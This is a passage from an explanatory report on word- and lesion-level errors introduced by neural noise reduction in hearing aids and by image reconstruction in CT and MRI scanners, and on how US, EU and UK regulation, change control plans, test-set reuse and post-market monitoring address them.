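In their experiments with PESQ as a training target, de Oliveira and colleagues therefore used only recognisers that do not model how one word follows from another. On the harder recordings, one recogniser got 90.6% of the words right before enhancement. This fell to 86.4% with the network trained without PESQ and to 83.3% with the one trained with the most weight on PESQ. Training for a better quality score thus seems to have reduced both listeners' approval and the number of words recognised. On the easier recordings, which resembled the training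 data, the same recogniser scored about 98% with every version, so the harm did not show.

Many studies may have missed the problem because they tested on easy recordings. *PASE* notes that most studies that check for changed words use recordings with a high SNR, where generative networks tend to be reliable. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a larger test set of 913 recordings with written transcripts, including much noisier speech. In one example with heavy noise, enhancement based on language models sounded plausible but replaced, added and dropped many words. The paper's own method kept the words more consistent, so the problem may be partly fixable.

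Speech recognisers can also hallucinate. Whisper, another strong recogniser, sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and its accuracy on one recording fell to −2,061% because invented words count against the score. An evaluator who doesn't read the transcript could blame the hearing device for the recogniser's errors.

Isolated or nonsense words would help here, as they do in listening tests. The evaluator could compare the recogniser's errors on the processed and unprocessed recordings, then confirm any pattern with listeners. This would work for masks as well as generative networks.

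No manufacturer of the hearing aids and implant processors described in earlier sections presents its noise reduction as generative, although most publish little about their networks. The Phonak Audéo Sphere uses a mask. Size and speed are obstacles to using generative networks in these devices for now. The generative network in the listening experiment has 65 million parameters, compared with 4.5 million in the Sphere, and it has to run several times to clean one recording. Phones have more computing power, so an app that cleans speech and streams it to a hearing aid could use such a network sooner.

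### Whether regulators require these tests

FDA does not appear to require a search for unforeseen hallucinations in image reconstruction. Delfino and colleagues cite the hip case as a failure that traditional metrics may not reliably detect, and say researchers still need to develop tools for finding such errors. Kc and colleagues work at FDA, but their paper states that it does not represent the agency's policy. They offer sFRC as an optional bench test for developers and have published the code.

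The clearance files described earlier contain nothing equivalent. Subtle Medical's check for false lesions in AiMIFY comes closest, but it covered only one type of finding in one organ. Neither the acoustic limits on over-the-counter hearing aids nor the special controls for self-fitting ones require manufacturers to compare words or consonants before and after noise reduction. A US manufacturer can meet these requirements without looking for this kind of error, so buyers have to ask the manufacturer whether it has checked.

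## Meeting the rules for AI devices and monitoring them after release

The rules described so far apply whether or not a device contains a neural network. Regulators have started to add documents specifically for AI, and these could in principle require a search for hidden errors, which the general rules do not require. In the United States, most of these documents are only advice.

### Which US documents are binding

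| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, on predetermined change control plans | Law | Yes |
| Guidance on change control plans for AI devices | Final, August 2025 | No, but a plan that FDA authorises limits what its manufacturer can change |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft, January 2025 | No |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | Published August 2026 | No |
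| Guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 | Work plan, October 2026 | No |

Section 515C is the legal basis for plans such as Samsung's, which let a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new submission. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, explains that the law took effect without needing guidance and covers every type of device, and that plans are optional.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends what a plan for an AI device should contain. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes FDA's standard caution that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A manufacturer's own plan has more force than the guidance because, once FDA authorises it, a change outside the limits the manufacturer proposed will usually need a new submission.

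Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need FDA's review, so most professionally fitted hearing aids, which are exempt from 510(k), don't need one.

FDA's broader document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what to include in a submission for an AI device and how to manage the device throughout its life. It also covers monitoring after release, because AI can hallucinate and become less accurate over time. FDA marks the document as a draft that is "not for implementation". In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, the director of FDA's device center, said the center planned to finalise it (MedTech Dive, 2026).

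The draft was only on FDA's second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. No final version had appeared by early December 2026. Manufacturers can follow the draft voluntarily, but buyers can't assume they have.

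### Whether a reconstruction network counts as generative AI

FDA (2026) released its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

Much of the debate concerns chatbots, but the paper's definition of generative AI is broad enough to be relevant to hearing aids and scanners. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes it as covering models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content, including images and audio. This includes a network that produces new speech to fit a noisy recording, but probably not a mask that turns down frequency bands. An MRI network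 that fills in missing data with typical anatomy is harder to classify. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which suggests that the trade press, at least, does not count existing reconstruction products as generative AI.

The classification could matter because some of the proposed tests would suit reconstruction well. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes benchmarking on reusable datasets, followed by clinical confirmation. The second stage could include shadow deployment, where the device processes real cases but doctors don't act on its output. For a scanner, doctors could keep using the conventional image while researchers compared it with the network's.

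FDA does not seem to plan a separate standard of evidence for generative devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm also notes that FDA published its first AI discussion paper in 2019 and its main guidance years later. FDA authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020, before that guidance, so manufacturers may again learn what FDA expects from individual decisions before any guidance exists.

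### European and UK law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires devices above class I to have certification from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices.

| Product | Usual EU class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid | IIa | It delivers energy, in the form of sound, to the body |
| Cochlear implant, including the external processor | III | It is an active implant, and accessories share its class |
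| Reconstruction software in a CT scanner | IIb | The scanner emits ionising radiation, and its software shares its class |
| Reconstruction software in an MRI scanner | IIa | The software shares the scanner's class |
| Separate software that enhances images for diagnosis | IIa or higher | The class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause |

Hearing aids undergo outside review in Europe, which most professionally fitted aids do not need in the United States. For class IIa devices, however, the notified body examines the technical files of only a representative sample of products, so it may never look closely at a particular noise-reduction network. The manufacturer must also write a clinical evaluation to support the benefits it claims, but the regulation does not list specific tests for missing consonants or lesions.

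The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Standalone image-enhancement software clearly qualifies. The status of a network inside a hearing aid is less clear, because a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people. A manufacturer could argue that noise reduction has no safety function and that its failure endangers no one.

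For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, control of the training data, automatic event logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the manufacturer must state in the instructions which measure of accuracy it used. This is useful to buyers, but a manufacturer that chose SSIM, the image-similarity score, could report a high value for a network that deletes small lesions.

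Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. A manufacturer should check the consolidated text before relying on either date, because the amendments determine both when the duties start and whether they apply.

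Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA. Like the FDA, the MHRA is still working out its approach to generative AI. Officials from both agencies discussed frameworks for regulating it at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

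### A change plan for a retrained network

Retraining is the change most specific to AI, but public records contain little information about it. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 416 AI devices and found at least one reported update for 101 of them. Retraining on new data was reported for only six of these, and the amount of data for only three.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document is not binding either, and it notes that some countries may not accept such plans. It asks for acceptance limits that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and for a mechanism that stops any change that fails them. Like FDA's guidance, it divides a plan into three parts: the changes,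 the methods for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks.

A plan for a hypothetical CT reconstruction network might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on more scans from the same scanner models, doses and body regions |
| Outside the plan | Lower doses, new scanner models, new claims |
| Test set | Raw data from patients with 310 confirmed liver lesions of 10 mm or less, never used in training |
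| Acceptance limit | Readers find no more than 5 percentage points fewer lesions than with the original network, with 97.5% confidence |
| Failed change | The company records the result and does not release the version |
| Release | Hospitals receive the version number, a summary of the results and the date of the change |

The number of lesions comes from a standard formula for showing that one method is not much worse than another:

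n = (1.96 + 0.84)² p / d²

Here d is the permitted loss (0.05) and p is the share of lesions that readers find with one version but not the other. If p is 0.10 and the two versions are equally good, the new version has an 80% chance of passing a test with about 310 lesions. The company would need more lesions if several came from the same patient.

Manufacturers should test each new version against the original network as well as the previous release, so that small losses can't build up. FDA likewise says the risk assessment should compare each change with the unmodified device and consider all the changes together. Another manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA cleared, before any changes were made under the plan.

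FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, so it needs no new submission. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission because that change isn't in the plan. The accuracy limit is a useful safeguard here because detection has a right answer to measure against. A plan for image reconstruction that limited only noise and sharpness would give much weaker protection.

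The same structure would suit a noise-reduction network in a self-fitting hearing aid. The test set would contain isolated words in noise, many ending in quiet consonants, and the limit would apply to the number of words listeners repeat correctly. Samsung's existing plan, by contrast, requires no listening test for changes to noise suppression.

### When the test set becomes a training target

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare, but it becomes less trustworthy with each use. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues from universities and the FDA explain that developers can learn features of the test data from the results and build them into the next version, even by accident.

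Part of the problem is that a network can pass by luck. In the example above, a network that is exactly 5 points worse than the original has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Retrained versions of one network tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

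Feedback from the test can also make the network worse at showing small lesions. Suppose that 250 of the 310 lesions measure 6 to 10 mm and the other 60 are smaller. After one retraining, the network shows 10 more of the larger lesions but 6 fewer of the smaller ones. The total rises by 4, so the developers keep the change and look for more like it. After several rounds, the network is worse at showing the smallest lesions in every hospital that uses it. The validation process caused this loss because the developers chose changes by their total score on the test images, even though nobody trained the network on those images.

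A separate limit for the smallest lesions would catch this trade-off, though 60 lesions are too few to set it precisely. The company can also give the test set to a separate team that reports only "pass" or "fail", so the developers can learn much less from the results. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA's guidance on change plans calls for sequestered test data, which is kept away from the developers.

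Even a pass or fail result gives developers information that may affect their choice of a second version, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Five tests in a row involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible versions. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 2.5% risk of a wrong pass equally among all 31. In the CT example, this would raise the number of lesions needed from about 310 to about 640.

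Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. When a version passes, its share of the permitted risk moves on to later tests. The corrections also account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these corrections controlled the risk of approving a bad update and allowed substantially more good updates to pass than earlier methods did. They make it safer to reuse a test set, but they don't fix one that is unrepresentative, so the company should still add new patients from time to time.

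The risk is greatest when developers use a computed metric to choose the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* discusses language models that grade other AI systems, and proposes that an independent clinical evaluation should confirm any change selected using such a grader. The same principle makes sense for hearing aids and scanners, so listeners or radiologists should test any update selected using HASPI or a model observer.

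### Why incident reports miss plausible errors

After release, manufacturers in the United States must report to FDA any deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and any malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. European law imposes similar duties for serious incidents. These reporting systems work well when a battery burns someone or a scanner stops during an examination, because the people present know that something went wrong.

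A manufacturer learns of a plausible error only if someone discovers that the output was wrong, suspects the processing and files a report. Suppose a reconstruction network removes a lesion from one in every 2,000 scans. Over 200,000 scans a year, it would remove 100 lesions. If later scans reveal half of them, doctors suspect the network in one of every 25 of those cases, and half of those doctors report it, the manufacturer would receive one report a year for 100 errors.

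The middle step is the hardest. When a doctor sees a tumour on a later scan, there are two more familiar explanations than a network error: it has grown since, or the first reader overlooked it. To check the network, someone would have to reconstruct the original raw data by a conventional method, but hospitals often delete raw data long before the next scan.

Clinicians are somewhat more likely to discover invented detail than deleted detail, because a false lesion can lead to further tests that find nothing. Incident reports will therefore tend to overstate how common invented detail is relative to deleted detail.

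Hearing-aid users are less able than radiologists to catch processing errors, because they have no later scan to reveal a mistake and no training in how the processing fails. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), summarising FDA's discussion paper, notes that patients' limited expertise can make errors harder to recognise, which may justify stricter controls on generative AI that patients use directly. The argument applies equally to noise reduction in hearing aids.

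Evaluators should search FDA's recall database and MAUDE, its public collection of incident reports, for the product they are assessing, although two errors described earlier came to light in other ways. A second scan exposed the false cartilage damage, and the diffusion bias in GE's older MRI network appeared in its successor's clearance file. A cluster of similar complaints is worth investigating, but the absence of complaints is very weak evidence that a network does not delete things. Evaluators also can't calculate an error rate from MAUDE, because it doesn't record how often people use a device or how many problems go unreported.

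### Monitoring that does not depend on complaints

A network with fixed parameters can still perform worse in use. A hospital may change its scan settings, treat different patients or add a second network that processes the same images. A hearing-aid user may lose more hearing or start working in a noisier place. Useful monitoring therefore has to compare the network's output with a more reliable reference or repeat a task with a known answer.

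| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conventional scans of a sample of patients | Invented or deleted detail anywhere in the image | Errors too rare for the sample | Scanner time and, for CT, extra radiation |
| Phantom checks with faint inserts | Sudden changes after a repair or software update | Errors that depend on anatomy | A few minutes per check |
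| Logs of listening situations | How often users are in noise and which programs they choose | Words and alarms that users did not hear | Privacy |
| Repeat listening tests with the network on and off | Loss of speech understanding | Sounds that the test does not include | Appointment time |

The most informative check for MRI is to add a full conventional scan periodically. A hospital that scans 5,000 patients a year and does this for one in every 50 gets 100 comparisons. Finding no serious error in those 100 shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, so hospitals would need to pool their results to estimate the rate of rarer errors. For CT, a hospital can reconstruct the same raw data with and without the network, which needs no extra radiation. That comparison shows what the network changed, but not what a low-dose scan failed to record.

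Phantom checks are easy enough to run weekly and after every software update. A change in the visibility of a faint insert is a clear reason to stop and investigate. A stable result is less informative because phantoms lack anatomy.

Logs from hearing aids are easy to collect on a large scale. If many users switch the neural network off in restaurants after an update, the manufacturer should find out why. But users may leave it on because the sound is pleasant, even if they understand fewer words, so high usage is only indirect evidence of benefit.

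Repeat listening tests measure the benefit directly. One person's scores on a 50-word test are too uncertain to judge an update by, but averaging over 100 users reduces the uncertainty to about 1 percentage point. A manufacturer working with several clinics could therefore detect an average loss of 2 or 3 points. The tests would need new word lists, since users might remember the old ones.

FDA's discussion paper suggests some related methods for generative devices. Lenz lists periodic benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Sampled review would work poorly for image reconstruction if the clinicians saw only the network's image, because they would miss a plausible error as easily as the first reader did. They would need a conventional image to compare with the network's image.

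### Stricter tests before release or more monitoring afterwards

In its discussion paper, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring. The practical argument for this is that no affordable trial can find every rare error, since ruling out even a one-in-1,000 hallucination takes about 3,000 scans. Delaying release also has drawbacks. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful devices from patients and discourage investment.

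The case for stricter tests before release is that monitoring can miss errors. If a network deletes faint lesions or final consonants, ordinary complaints might not reveal the problem for years, while a trial with a few hundred known lesions or a few dozen listeners could find a large loss before anyone bought the product. Manufacturers also have a stronger incentive to finish a study when they can't sell the device without it.

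It is also unclear whether FDA would make the trade in practice. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The choice between testing before release and monitoring afterwards depends on whether developers can predict the error. They already know that networks tend to lose small, faint features, so testing for that loss before release is reasonable and fairly cheap. Rare errors in unusual patients are better suited to monitoring, provided that the plan includes reference scans or repeat listening tests and specifies who will pay for them. A monitoring plan that relies on user complaints should not excuse a manufacturer from any test before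 release.
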